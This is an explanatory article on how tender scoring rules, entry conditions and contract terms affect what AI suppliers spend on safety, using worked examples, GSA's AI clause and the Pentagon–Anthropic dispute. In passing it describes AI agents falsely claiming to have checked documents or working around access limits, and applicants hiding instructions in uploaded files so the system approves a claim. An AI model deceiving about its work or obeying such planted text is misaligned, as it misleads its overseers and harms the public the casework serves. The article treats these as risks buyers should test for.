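# How scoring rules in tenders shape what AI suppliers invest in safety

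## How a scored tender works and what AI suppliers can spend on safety

A tender is a formal competition in which suppliers submit offers for a contract under rules the buyer publishes in advance. Public bodies buy roads, hospital equipment and software this way. In the European Union, public purchasing of all kinds totals about €2.6 trillion a year, or 15% of GDP, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*. Governments now buy AI systems through the same procedures.

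A buyer that cares about quality as well as price has to decide how much more it will pay for a better offer. It can do this with a scoring rule, a published formula that combines each offer's price and other attributes into one number. The offer with the highest number wins. Economists call this kind of tender a scoring auction. A buyer of AI can include safety in the formula, which may affect both which supplier wins and how much suppliers spend on making their systems safe.

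In a hypothetical tender, a public agency wants an AI system for casework that will read applications, find the rules that apply and draft decisions for staff to sign. The system will also work as an agent, meaning that it will take steps on its own, in this case writing to applicants for missing papers and updating their files. The agency has set a price ceiling of €15m for the whole contract. It cares about price, capability (how much of the casework the system does well) and safety, and several suppliers want the work.

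### From notice to contract

In the United Kingdom, both competitive procedures begin when the buyer publishes a tender notice, according to the Welsh Government's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance*. In the notice or its accompanying documents, the buyer sets out the award criteria it will use to compare offers. Under the *Procurement Act 2023*, it must also describe how it will assess offers against those criteria, specify whether failing any of them disqualifies an offer, and indicate how much each one counts. The government's training text, *Module 7* (2024), lists three ways to indicate how much a criterion counts: percentages, a ranking, or a description such as "high" or "medium". The criteria must also relate to the subject matter of the contract, which probably makes it easier for the agency to give marks for the safety of the casework system than for a supplier's safety research in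 general.

Suppliers then submit sealed offers by a deadline. None sees a rival's price or promises, so each has to guess how safe and how cheap its offer must be to win.

Before marking the offers, a UK buyer must disregard any from a supplier that fails the conditions of participation, and it may disregard any that breach a procedural requirement. It may also disregard an offer with an abnormally low price, but only after giving the supplier a chance to show that it can do the work for that price. A supplier that left out the cost of monitoring might have to show this. Evaluators then mark the remaining offers on each criterion, and the scoring rule combines the marks. If no suitable offer is left, the buyer can start again or, under certain conditions, award the contract directly to a supplier of its choice.

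Before the award becomes final, the buyer sends each bidder a summary explaining why its offer won or lost. The buyer then publishes an award notice, which starts a mandatory standstill period, according to the civil service's *Procurement Act 2023* guidance on Procurement Pathway. The buyer and the winner enter into the contract after the standstill, and only then does anyone see how the system behaves on the agency's live cases.

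In the more flexible of the two UK procedures, a buyer can first publish a weight as a range. In an example in *Module 7*, the technical solution counts for 40% to 60%. The buyer must fix the number before it invites final offers, and it cannot make a change that would have altered which suppliers got through an earlier stage. A range is less useful than a fixed number to a supplier deciding months ahead how much to spend on safety.

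### Weights, price formulas and entry conditions

Road building has one of the simplest scoring rules in use. *Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) describes the "A+B bidding" that 38 US states were using by 2003 for large projects where time mattered. Each contractor offers a price (A) and a number of days (B). The highway authority multiplies the days by a road user cost, which is the daily value of the time drivers lose because of the works, and adds the result to the price. If that cost is $10,000 a day, an offer of $5.0m and 100 days counts as $6.0m and beats an offer of $4.8m and 150 days, which counts as $6.3m. The contractor therefore has a reason to finish sooner whenever it can save a day for less than $10,000.

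A rule for the casework system does the same thing with marks. Suppose, as a starting point, that evaluators mark every criterion from 0 to 100 and that the agency publishes this rule:

total score = 0.5 × price mark + 0.3 × capability mark + 0.2 × safety mark

The multipliers are the weights. A weight is the share of the total score that the buyer gives to one criterion, so safety has a weight of 20% here. The agency also needs a price formula to turn euros into marks. A simple one measures the distance below the ceiling:

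price mark = 100 × (15 − price in €m) / 15

Under one formula, an offer of €12m gets 20 marks and an offer of €9m gets 40. Other formulas compare each price with the cheapest offer, and the choice of formula can change the winner.

The weights and the price formula together determine how much a safety mark is worth in euros. Cutting the price by €1m adds 6.7 price marks, or 3.3 points of total score. A supplier could gain the same 3.3 points with 16.7 more safety marks, so one safety mark is worth €60,000. A supplier should raise its safety mark if each extra mark costs less than that, and otherwise cut its price. The agency has chosen this exchange rate even if it has never calculated it. *Module 7* recommends stress-testing criteria and weights as part of preparing the method, and this calculation is a reasonable place to start.

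A criterion's published weight can still be misleading. Its effective weight is how much it separates the bidders' total scores, which also depends on how far their marks on it differ. If every offer gets 80 marks for safety, a weight of 20% adds 16 points to each, so the effective weight of safety is zero.

An entry condition, by contrast, is a pass-or-fail requirement that earns a supplier no marks. The price ceiling is an entry condition, so the agency would reject an offer of €15.1m however safe the system was. The agency could also set one for safety, such as requiring the system to refuse at least 95% of a list of harmful requests. A system that refuses 99% would then have no advantage over one that refuses 95%, unless the agency also gave marks for the difference.

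EU law already requires buyers to publish relative weights when they award on more than price. Asker and Cantillon see this as effectively mandating scoring auctions. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a minimum weight of 30% for quality, or 50% in labour-intensive contracts. Buyers could still award on price alone where specifications or contract conditions ensure quality. "Quality" in the proposal includes both technical merit and security, so a buyer of AI could apparently meet the minimum by giving weight to capability and none to safety.

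A scoring rule affects suppliers' spending only if they believe the buyer will stick to it. Asker and Cantillon note that commitment is essential when the scoring rule differs from the buyer's own preferences, because the buyer will be tempted to pick a different offer once it has seen them all. The law usually binds a public agency to its call for tenders. A private company would have to bind itself, for example by signing a contract with the bidders beforehand, or build a record of keeping to its rules.

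### What safety means here, and what a buyer can check

"Safety" in a purchase like this covers at least six things, and a buyer can observe some of them much better than others.

Reliability is the easiest to test. The agency has an archive of closed cases and knows the right outcome of most of them, so it can run each system on a sample and count the errors. It can also test directly whether a system refuses harmful requests, such as a clerk asking to see a neighbour's file or an applicant asking for help forging a payslip. The agency can send several hundred such requests, but it has to mix in legitimate ones, because otherwise a system that refused everything would get full marks.

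Resistance to attack is harder to test. An applicant could hide text in an uploaded document that instructs the system to approve the claim. The agency can hire testers to try this, and if they succeed, it has found a weakness. If they fail, it has learned less, because real attackers will have more time and more attempts.

The agency can test only part of what a supplier offers on monitoring and incident response, and has to rely on the supplier's promises for the rest. Monitoring means that a person or a second system reviews the agent's actions and can stop them. In a trial, the agency can inspect the logs and plant errors to see whether anyone notices, but it can't observe how many reviewers the supplier will employ two years later. Incident response covers how fast the supplier withdraws a faulty update and whom it tells. The agency can read the response plan and rehearse it.

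Honest behaviour by agents is probably the hardest to check before the award. The agency wants a system that reports what it did, does not claim to have checked a document it never opened, and does not work around limits on its access. A well-made false report looks just like a true one, and good conduct on a few hundred trial cases is limited evidence of how the system will behave on the next hundred thousand.

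Advice for buyers is roughly similar. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* tells procurement teams to look at reliability, robustness, known failure modes, logging and human oversight, and to write rollback and incident response procedures into the contract. For innovative systems, it also recommends access to a trial environment. It briefly mentions misuse but not the honesty of agents.

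Many buyers don't check even the easy parts. *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) analysed thousands of state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. It classed 77% of the provisions as standard boilerplate, while about 3% dealt with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. It also found that standard procurement typically lacks the capacity to assess an algorithm's risks. These figures cover contract clauses, not scoring rules, but an agency that can't write a safety clause is unlikely to score safety well.

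### Kinds of safety spending

Whether a scoring rule can move a supplier's spending on safety depends on when the supplier pays and on who else benefits.

A supplier pays an up-front cost before it bids, so losing bidders pay it too. Theorists call such costs all-pay. A winner-paid cost falls only on the supplier that gets the contract. Separately, some spending improves the product for all of a supplier's customers, and some is useful only to the agency.

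| | Shared by all customers | Specific to this contract |
|---|---|---|
| Up-front | Training the underlying model to refuse harmful requests and ignore hidden instructions | Testing and adjusting the system on the agency's sample cases before the deadline |
| Winner-paid | A round-the-clock incident team that the supplier sets up only if it wins, and that then serves everyone | Staff and computing power to monitor the agent's work on the agency's files |

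A supplier that loses the tender keeps the better-trained model and can offer it to the next buyer. Its work on the agency's sample cases becomes worthless, so a supplier that thinks it is unlikely to win will do little of it. Winner-paid costs carry no such risk, and the supplier can include them in its price. Timing can change which category a cost falls into. Monitoring software that exists before the bid is an up-front cost, but the same software promised in the bid is winner-paid. Many suppliers build on a model that another company trained, so they can do little about the top left cell except choose a different model.

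Public figures on what developers spend on safety are scarce, and they measure different things. The most direct comes from the AI company Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development computing power ("compute") in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers only one week and leaves out salaries. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report, among other things, how they allocate their compute.

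Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data note by You from the research group Epoch AI. Research and development is only part of that total. As a rough upper bound, safety research used less than $600m of compute in the quarter if the July week was typical, and perhaps much less. Even a tenth of that bound would be several times the agency's entire €15m. The median US state AI contract is even smaller, about $1 million in the 2023 data that Kim and Kesari used. So one tender of this size is very unlikely to change how a leading developer trains its models, although many buyers with similar rules might.

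Costs that only the winner pays are small enough for one tender to influence. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI put the overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20% of compute. OpenAI gave that figure around the time it paused some of its frontier training, and the figure may not apply to a finished product. If it did, and running the casework system took €2m of compute over the contract, monitoring would add €400,000. At €60,000 a mark, a supplier would include monitoring only if it expected to gain at least seven more safety marks.

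Other attempts to measure safety effort are less precise. In a newspaper opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) used a rough estimate of staffing to argue that investment in safety roles looks like "a rounding error" compared with the money going into capability. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort companies' publications into safety and other work by their titles. That measures what companies choose to publish, which may differ a good deal from what they spend.

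Spending on safety also takes resources from other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two. Which choice harms customers less depends on how much they gain from the developer finishing its frontier work. The model includes a regulator and no tender, but a bidder faces a similar trade-off. Taking compute from customers makes the service slower or more expensive, and taking it from capability research eventually lowers the bidder's capability score. A supplier therefore gives up more by spending on safety when the scoring rule gives more weight to price and capability.

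### Who wins, and what suppliers invest in

A scoring rule affects both which supplier wins and what all the suppliers, including the losers, spend on safety. A rule that selects a good supplier doesn't necessarily lead suppliers to spend the right amount on safety.

If the agency doubles the weight on safety and gives suppliers six weeks to bid, most won't have time to retrain a model, so up-front spending will hardly change, though some may promise more monitoring. The new weight can still change which supplier wins, because one supplier's model may already have been safer. In that case, the agency gets a safer system even though the new weight didn't lead any supplier to build one.

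With two years' notice, every serious bidder might instead invest in safety until their safety marks were nearly equal. The effective weight of safety would then be close to zero, and the contract would go to whichever supplier was ahead on price and capability, perhaps the same one as before. The safety criterion would have made every offer safer, but someone looking only at the award would conclude that it had no effect.

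A heavy weight on safety can lead the buyer to choose the safest supplier and still reduce how much suppliers invest in safety. If one supplier starts far ahead on safety and everybody knows it, its rivals have little reason to spend money on a tender they expect to lose, and the leader has little reason to improve because it faces no real challenge.

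## Choosing whether safety is an entry condition, a scored criterion or a contract term

A buyer can also make safety a contract term, which binds only the winning supplier and takes effect once the work begins. A tender can combine contract terms with entry conditions and scored criteria, and it probably should, because AI safety is so varied.

### What each option rewards

Take the monitoring of the casework system, which in the earlier example would cost about €400,000 over the contract.

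If the agency makes monitoring an entry condition, every bidder has to demonstrate a working version before the deadline, so losing bidders pay to develop one too.

If the agency scores monitoring instead, a supplier will add it and keep improving it as long as each extra safety mark costs less than the €60,000 it is worth.

If safety is a contract term, the agency publishes the requirement with the tender, each bidder adds the cost of meeting it to its price, and only the winner spends the money. As with an entry condition, a supplier gains nothing by doing more than the term requires.

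Only a scored criterion rewards a supplier for being safer than the buyer asked, but entry conditions and contract terms reward suppliers for complying at lower cost. A supplier that can provide the required monitoring for €200,000 less than its rivals can cut its price by that much, which is worth about 0.7 points under the example rule.

When safety is scored, a low price can make up for poor safety. Under the example rule, a system with 100 safety marks earns 20 points more than one with 0, and a supplier can gain the same 20 points by cutting its price by €6m. An agency that would never accept a system with 0 marks, however cheap, also needs an entry condition. But each entry condition may remove bidders, and with fewer rivals the winner can charge more.

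Contract terms work only if the agency enforces them. If bidders expect the agency never to look at the monitoring logs, the least scrupulous bidder can leave the €400,000 out of its price and may win by underbidding the rest.

### Why scoring usually beats a minimum standard

Many buyers set minimum standards and then pick the cheapest offer that meets them. Asker and Cantillon prove that, under certain assumptions, a buyer never does worse on average by scoring quality instead, if the scoring rule reflects what the buyer values.

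For example, suppose suppliers X and Y offer equally capable casework systems. A system with 50 safety marks costs X €9.0m to deliver and costs Y €8.8m. Raising the mark by k above 50 adds €750 × k² to X's cost and €1,500 × k² to Y's, so each extra mark costs more than the last. The agency actually values each mark at €60,000, and the winner charges the highest price that still beats the other supplier.

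| Rule | Winner | Safety marks | Price | Price minus €60,000 per mark above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 60, then lowest price | Y | 60 | €9.08m | €8.48m |
| Minimum of 70, then lowest price | X | 70 | €9.40m | €8.20m |
| Minimum of 80, then lowest price | X | 80 | €10.15m | €8.35m |
| Scoring at €60,000 a mark | X | 90 | €10.60m | €8.20m |

The agency wants the figure in the last column to be as low as possible. A minimum of 60 is too lax, and the contract goes to the supplier that is worse at safety. A minimum of 80 makes Y so expensive that X can charge a lot more. A minimum of 70 does as well as scoring, but only because 70 happens to be the level at which Y, the runner-up, stops finding extra safety worthwhile. To choose 70 deliberately, the agency would have to know Y's costs, whereas scoring doesn't require it to know any supplier's costs.

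The general proof works the same way. Since quality costs money, suppliers facing a minimum will offer exactly the minimum and compete on price. Under either rule, competition leaves the buyer, on average, with the value that the second-best supplier could have created. Scoring lets that supplier choose the quality level that suits it best instead of holding it to the minimum, so the value it could create is at least as high.

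The result depends on several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful for AI safety.

The weights have to match what the buyer values. Suppose the agency values a safety mark at €60,000 but publishes a rule that makes it worth only €10,000, for example by giving safety a weight of 4% and price 60%. In the example, Y would win with about 53 marks at a price of €9.0m. The figure in the last column would be €8.80m, which is worse than under any of the three minimums. A buyer that is unwilling to give safety a serious weight may do better with a minimum.

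Asker and Cantillon also assume that the buyer can write quality into the contract and hold the supplier to it. That is reasonable for error rates on closed cases, but much less so for whether an agent reports honestly on its own work. They assume that suppliers' costs are independent and that no supplier is known in advance to be stronger than the others. But bidders that build on the same underlying AI model will tend to have related costs, and some AI suppliers have well-known leads. Finally, they assume that the score changes linearly with price, as it does in the example rule but not in rules that compare each price with the cheapest offer.

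Two further limits seem more important when applying the theorem to AI tenders. In the model, only the winner pays for quality, so we can learn little from it about safety training that suppliers finish before they bid. The model also assumes that the buyer's valuation of quality changes smoothly. If the agency faces a hard legal limit, such as a ban on disclosing one applicant's file to another, then falling just short of it is a serious failure, and an entry condition describes the agency's preferences better than a price per mark. The theorem compares scoring with minimums followed by a price contest, so it is not evidence against setting a minimum and scoring whatever lies above it.

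### How a weak minimum can lower safety

A minimum standard can also change what companies further up the supply chain do. Many bidders for the casework contract would adapt a model that another company trained. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist firm that adapts it. It shows that a weak safety requirement on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no requirement would. The paper is about regulation, but an entry condition would put these bidders in much the same position as the specialist.

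In the simplest version of the model, the developer first brings the system to a safety level g, at a cost of g². The specialist then raises it to a final level s, at a cost of (s − g)². The product earns revenue equal to s, which the two firms share. Suppose that they split it equally:

developer's profit = 0.5 × s − g²

specialist's profit = 0.5 × s − (s − g)²

With no requirement, the developer chooses g = 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25. The final safety level is 0.50, and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875.

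Now suppose that the specialist must reach at least 0.38, which is below the product's current safety level of 0.50. The developer can now do no safety work and rely on the specialist to reach 0.38, which the specialist will do because it still makes a small profit. The developer loses 0.06 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs, so its profit rises slightly, while final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.38. Without the requirement, doing no safety work would not have been worthwhile for the developer, because the specialist would have stopped at 0.25.

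These numbers come from applying the paper's formulas to an equal revenue split. In the paper's worked example, the firms instead bargain over their shares, and safety falls only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49. The developer's profit roughly doubles, while the specialist's falls to zero. Laufer and colleagues also prove that every game of this simple kind has some requirement that backfires, as long as both firms get part of the revenue. The range of such requirements widens as the developer's share grows.

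The same model shows two ways to avoid the problem. A requirement at or above the existing level of safety cannot lower it, and requirements on both firms can leave everyone better off. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, final safety doubles to 1 and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both firms would have liked to invest more from the start, but neither could trust the other to do so. The requirements ensure that both do. Laufer and colleagues found the same pattern in 49,686 simulated games in which the firms also invested in performance. Safety fell when the requirement was just below the unregulated level and applied mostly to the specialist.

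It is unclear how far this carries over to tenders. The model has only one developer, so the specialist can't switch to another. In a real tender, a bidder using an unsafe AI model could move to a safer one, and a developer that cut its safety work would lose customers. The effect also depends on the developer noticing the requirement and responding to it. One €15m contract is too small for that, so a whole government, or several, would have to apply the condition to their suppliers. In that case the risk seems real enough to plan for.

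The practical advice costs little to follow anyway. Before setting a minimum, the agency should find out how current systems perform. If they already refuse 97% of harmful requests, a minimum of 95% will at best have no effect. The agency can also test the underlying model separately from the finished system, so that the requirement affects both firms.

### Matching the option to each part of safety

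Reliability suits scoring, because it is easy to test and every avoided error has some value. Refusal of harmful requests suits a minimum standard with extra marks for exceeding it, since some failures would rule a system out at any price. Resistance to attack is similar, but tests reveal less about it, so the agency might limit the minimum to well-known attacks.

The agency can give marks for the monitoring and incident response a supplier promises, but it should then write those promises into the contract. Otherwise the supplier can earn marks by promising staff it has no obligation to hire.

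The agency has to decide how rigid that promise should be. Suppliers often learn their true costs only after they win, and when that happens, Asker and Cantillon see an advantage in binding the winner to its total score instead of its exact offer. US highway authorities use a reward and penalty scheme of this kind. For the casework system, the winner could add monitoring that turned out to be cheap and charge €60,000 for each extra mark. It could also cut back on safety and refund €60,000 for each mark lost, so the agency would want the contract to set a minimum level of safety that the winner could not go below, even with a refund.

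The agency has the fewest options when it wants AI agents to behave honestly, because trials before the award reveal little about their honesty. It can still reserve the right in the contract to keep testing the system after the award and to switch it off.

### The US government's contract clause

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other federal agencies buy through, has taken roughly this approach to AI safety in general. Its clause GSAR 552.239-7001 took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers purchases of chatbots, agents and other products built on large language models (LLMs) when they handle government data. It would cover the casework system if a US federal agency bought it through GSA.

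GSA issued the clause in memo RGO-2026-01 as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that works as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contracting officers could use it before the start date and could add it to existing contracts. The main terms on safety are these:

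- The government may run automated assessments of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses.
- The contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases bias, or makes outputs worse or less truthful.
- The government may suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problem.
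- The contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, as *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds.

None of these terms sets a minimum level of safety for a model or gives a safer supplier an advantage in winning the contract, so an agency that wants to reward safety still has to score it.

The seven-day notice applies when a supplier weakens the guardrails it delivered. A supplier with strict guardrails therefore has to report any material loosening, while one that delivered few has little to report. If the agency recorded the tested level of safety at the award and made it the contractual baseline, suppliers would at least have to maintain the safety that earned them marks.

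The right to suspend is stronger because it gives the winner a reason to keep the system safe throughout the contract, even in ways that nobody could test beforehand. But the government need not show that anything went wrong, so bidders face a risk they can't control and may raise their prices to cover it. GSA did limit one cost. If it ends a contract because of the supplier's failings, the supplier owes at most 25% of the value of the affected order towards decommissioning, Will reports. On a $15m order, that would be $3.75m.

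The clause covers only some model developers. Contractors must pass its requirements on to subcontractors that handle government data. A developer that runs its model on its own servers for the contractor handles that data, so it is probably covered. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download does not handle the data, so the contractor alone carries the obligations. Nvidia argued for this during the consultation, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The rule is sensible for protecting data, but its drawback for safety is that in some purchases only the downstream firm has duties. Laufer and colleagues warn about this arrangement, although the clause sets no minimum that could trigger the effect they describe.

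GSA's June draft was broader and would have let the government test models without notice on benchmarks it did not disclose, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Suppliers find it harder to prepare for secret tests, which makes the results more trustworthy, but they also can't tell which improvements the buyer wants.

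### Bias rules as an entry condition

US agencies must also apply an entry condition on model outputs. A July 2025 executive order requires them to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and White House memorandum M-26-04 instructs them on how to carry out the order when buying LLMs.

The principles have been difficult to put into a contract. GSA removed the list of principles from its final clause. Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. Contractors must still provide, on request, documentation and testing methods related to the principles. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, says the changes show "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: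 Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but told Will that she doesn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could use the phrase to turn away suppliers whose content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter clause makes that harder but still possible.

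Their objections apply to any pass-or-fail condition, including one on safety. A supplier judged unfairly on a vague criterion may lose a few marks if the criterion is scored, but can lose the whole contract if it is an entry condition. A buyer should therefore keep entry conditions for things it can define and test precisely, which rules out a requirement as vague as "the system must be safe".

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

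Entry conditions for AI can also work against safety measures. In the clearest recent example, the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, excluded Anthropic after the company refused to drop two limits on how customers could use its Claude models.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told officials that the department's AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. It refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Claude removed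 within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this account from the appeals court's opinion. The government also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

The department wanted the law to be the only limit on how it used the system. Anthropic was willing to supply the department, but not for those two purposes. The department's legal case was that keeping Claude in its information systems, whether its staff or its contractors put it there, created a national-security risk of the kind that a 2018 procurement law covers. Anthropic argues that a company's refusal to change its terms is not evidence of hostility, and that Congress entitled it to notice and a chance to respond before the department labelled it a risk.

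On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a Northern California federal district court's decision on a parallel designation of the company. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic also argues US firms could now be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands. On 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive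 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Whatever the courts decide, the dispute shows that the usual definition of safety is incomplete. Buyers normally want a system to refuse harmful requests, but they may disagree with the supplier about which requests are harmful. Anthropic saw the two limits as safeguards, while the department saw them as restrictions on lawful work. Adding "refuses harmful requests" as a scored criterion would not settle that disagreement, because the marks would depend on whose list of harmful requests the evaluators used.

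The form of the demand also mattered, because the department treated "any lawful use" as pass or fail, so nothing else about Claude could compensate. Under a scoring rule, a supplier that kept its limits might have lost some marks and made them up on price or capability. Other suppliers could see what they might lose by keeping such limits, and those that depend on defence work now have a strong reason to give theirs up. That is a guess about incentives, and it doesn't follow that they will spend less on reliability or resistance to attack, which a military buyer presumably wants as much as anyone.

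GSA considered a similar rule for civilian purchases and dropped it. Its March draft barred AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's discretionary policies, according to Wiley's earlier alert, *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*. The draft also included a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", which GSA removed in June (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The final clause still overrides a supplier's terms of service where the two conflict.

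The Pentagon made its demand when Claude was already in use, after Anthropic had spent money on serving the department. The main lesson for the casework agency is to state such demands earlier, by listing in the tender notice any task a supplier might refuse, such as flagging applicants for fraud investigation. Suppliers that object can then stay out before they have spent anything, and the rest can price the work.

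## How the formula and the weights decide who wins

Once the casework agency decides to score safety, it has to choose a price formula and weights. Either choice can change the winner, even if every offer stays the same.

### One set of offers, three winners

Suppose that three suppliers meet all the entry conditions and submit these offers:

| Supplier | Safety mark | Capability mark | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
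| A | 90 | 75 | €12m |
| B | 65 | 95 | €10m |
| C | 50 | 70 | €6m |

A has the safest system, B has the most capable one and C is the cheapest. The agency uses a ratio formula, which gives the lowest price 100 marks and the other prices proportionally fewer:

price mark = 100 × lowest price / own price

C gets 100 price marks, B gets 60 and A gets 50. With weights of 20% for safety, 40% for capability and 40% for price, A's total score is 0.2 × 90 + 0.4 × 75 + 0.4 × 50 = 68. The same calculation for each supplier under three sets of weights gives three different winners:

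| Weights (safety / capability / price) | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 40 / 40 | 68 | 75 | 78 | C |
| 20 / 60 / 20 | 73 | 82 | 72 | B |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 77.5 | 73 | 66 | A |

Safety has the same weight in the first two rows, but the agency gets a safer system in the second because B happens to be safer than C as well as more capable. The effect of a weight on safety therefore depends on the other weights.

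A small change in the weights can also change the winner. Suppose capability and price always have equal weights and the agency gradually raises the weight on safety. C wins when the safety weight is below 33.3%, B wins between 33.3% and 37.5%, and A wins above 37.5%. An agency might think the difference between 33% and 38% is small, so it should test its rule on invented offers like these before publishing it.

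### What a safety mark is worth in money

Few people have a view on whether safety deserves 20% or 25% of a score. It is easier to judge whether the agency should pay €75,000 for one more safety mark. Under the linear price formula from the earlier example, which measures how far a price is below the €15m ceiling, that value depends only on the ceiling and two of the weights:

value of a safety mark = (safety weight / price weight) × (price ceiling / 100)

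The value is €75,000 under weights of 20/40/40 (safety first, price last), €150,000 under 20/60/20 and €375,000 under 50/30/20. Halving the weight on price from 40% to 20% doubles what the agency pays for safety, even if the weight on safety stays at 20%.

To decide whether €75,000 is a sensible amount to pay for one more mark, the agency needs a rough idea of what that mark represents in practice. If it meant 50 fewer serious errors over the contract, the agency would be offering €1,500 to avoid each error. That might be too little to prevent the disclosure of an applicant's medical file and too much to prevent a misspelt name.

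The money values also help explain why B beats C under the linear formula with weights of 20/40/40, although C won under the ratio formula with the same weights. A capability mark is worth €150,000 under these weights. B has 15 more safety marks and 25 more capability marks than C, together worth about €4.9m, and it charges only €4m more.

The price ceiling also affects who wins. If the agency lowered it from €15m to €12m, each mark would be worth a fifth less. B's quality advantage would then be worth €3.9m, just under the difference in price, so C would win. A finance department that sees the ceiling only as a budget limit could change the winner by accident.

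Dutch tender experts have proposed a similar check on whether quality matters at all. According to TELFA, a network of law firms, a court in Gelderland said there is no general rule for when quality has a "significant influence" on the ranking, but that buyers need some starting point. The Committee of Tender Experts then suggested a "limit value", which measures how far above the lowest price a bidder with top quality marks can go and still win. The agency could calculate a similar figure for safety alone. At €75,000 a mark, A's lead of 40 safety marks over C offsets a price difference of €3m, or 50% of C's price. If safety had a weight of only 2%, the same lead would offset €300,000, or 5%.

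### Published weight and effective weight

Multiplying a criterion's published weight by the gap between its highest and lowest marks gives a rough measure of its effective weight. Under the ratio formula, with weights of 20 for safety, 40 for capability and 40 for price, the three suppliers' scores differ by up to 8 points on safety, 10 on capability and 20 on price. By this measure, price has twice the effective weight of capability, although their published weights are the same.

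Now suppose the agency gives safety 50% of the total score, capability 30% and price 20%, but every safety mark lies between 88 and 92. Safety can then separate the suppliers by at most 2 points, compared with 7.5 for capability and 10 for price. If the safety marks are 92 for A, 90 for B and 88 for C, B wins with 85.5 points and C gets 85. A comes last with 78.5, even though it still has the safest system and safety still has the largest weight.

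This result is right if the three systems really are almost equally safe. It is a problem if the test was too easy, for example because every system refused nearly all the harmful requests. Evaluators can cause the same problem by treating a ten-point scale like school grades and giving almost everyone a 7 or an 8.

The agency could rescale the marks so that the safest supplier gets 100 and the least safe gets 0. Safety would then be certain to have its full effective weight, but a difference of 4 marks, which might be noise, would decide half of the score. A harder test is a better solution because it can reveal differences that the easy one missed.

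Andreyanov's *Mechanism Choice in Scoring Auctions* covers 3,228 Russian public tenders from 2011 to 2013 that used the linear price formula. Quality marks bunched together, with about a quarter at 99 or 100, partly because buyers capped what they rewarded. In one education tender, every firm that had taught more than about 500 people got full marks for experience. A safety criterion with a similar cap, such as full marks for any completed outside audit, would stop distinguishing between suppliers once most of them had reached it.

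Price marks can bunch as well. Under the linear formula, a supplier would have to work for free to get 100 marks. In the ten groups of tenders that Andreyanov examined, the average price mark was between 15 and 41, and the average quality mark was between 56 and 75. A published price weight of 40% may therefore have much less effect under a linear formula than under one that always gives the cheapest offer 100 marks.

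### Comparing the formulas

The linear formula is absolute, meaning that a supplier's price mark depends only on its own price. The ratio formula is relative, because the mark also depends on the lowest price that anyone offers. Another relative formula, the range formula, uses the highest price too:

price mark = 100 × (highest price − own price) / (highest price − lowest price)

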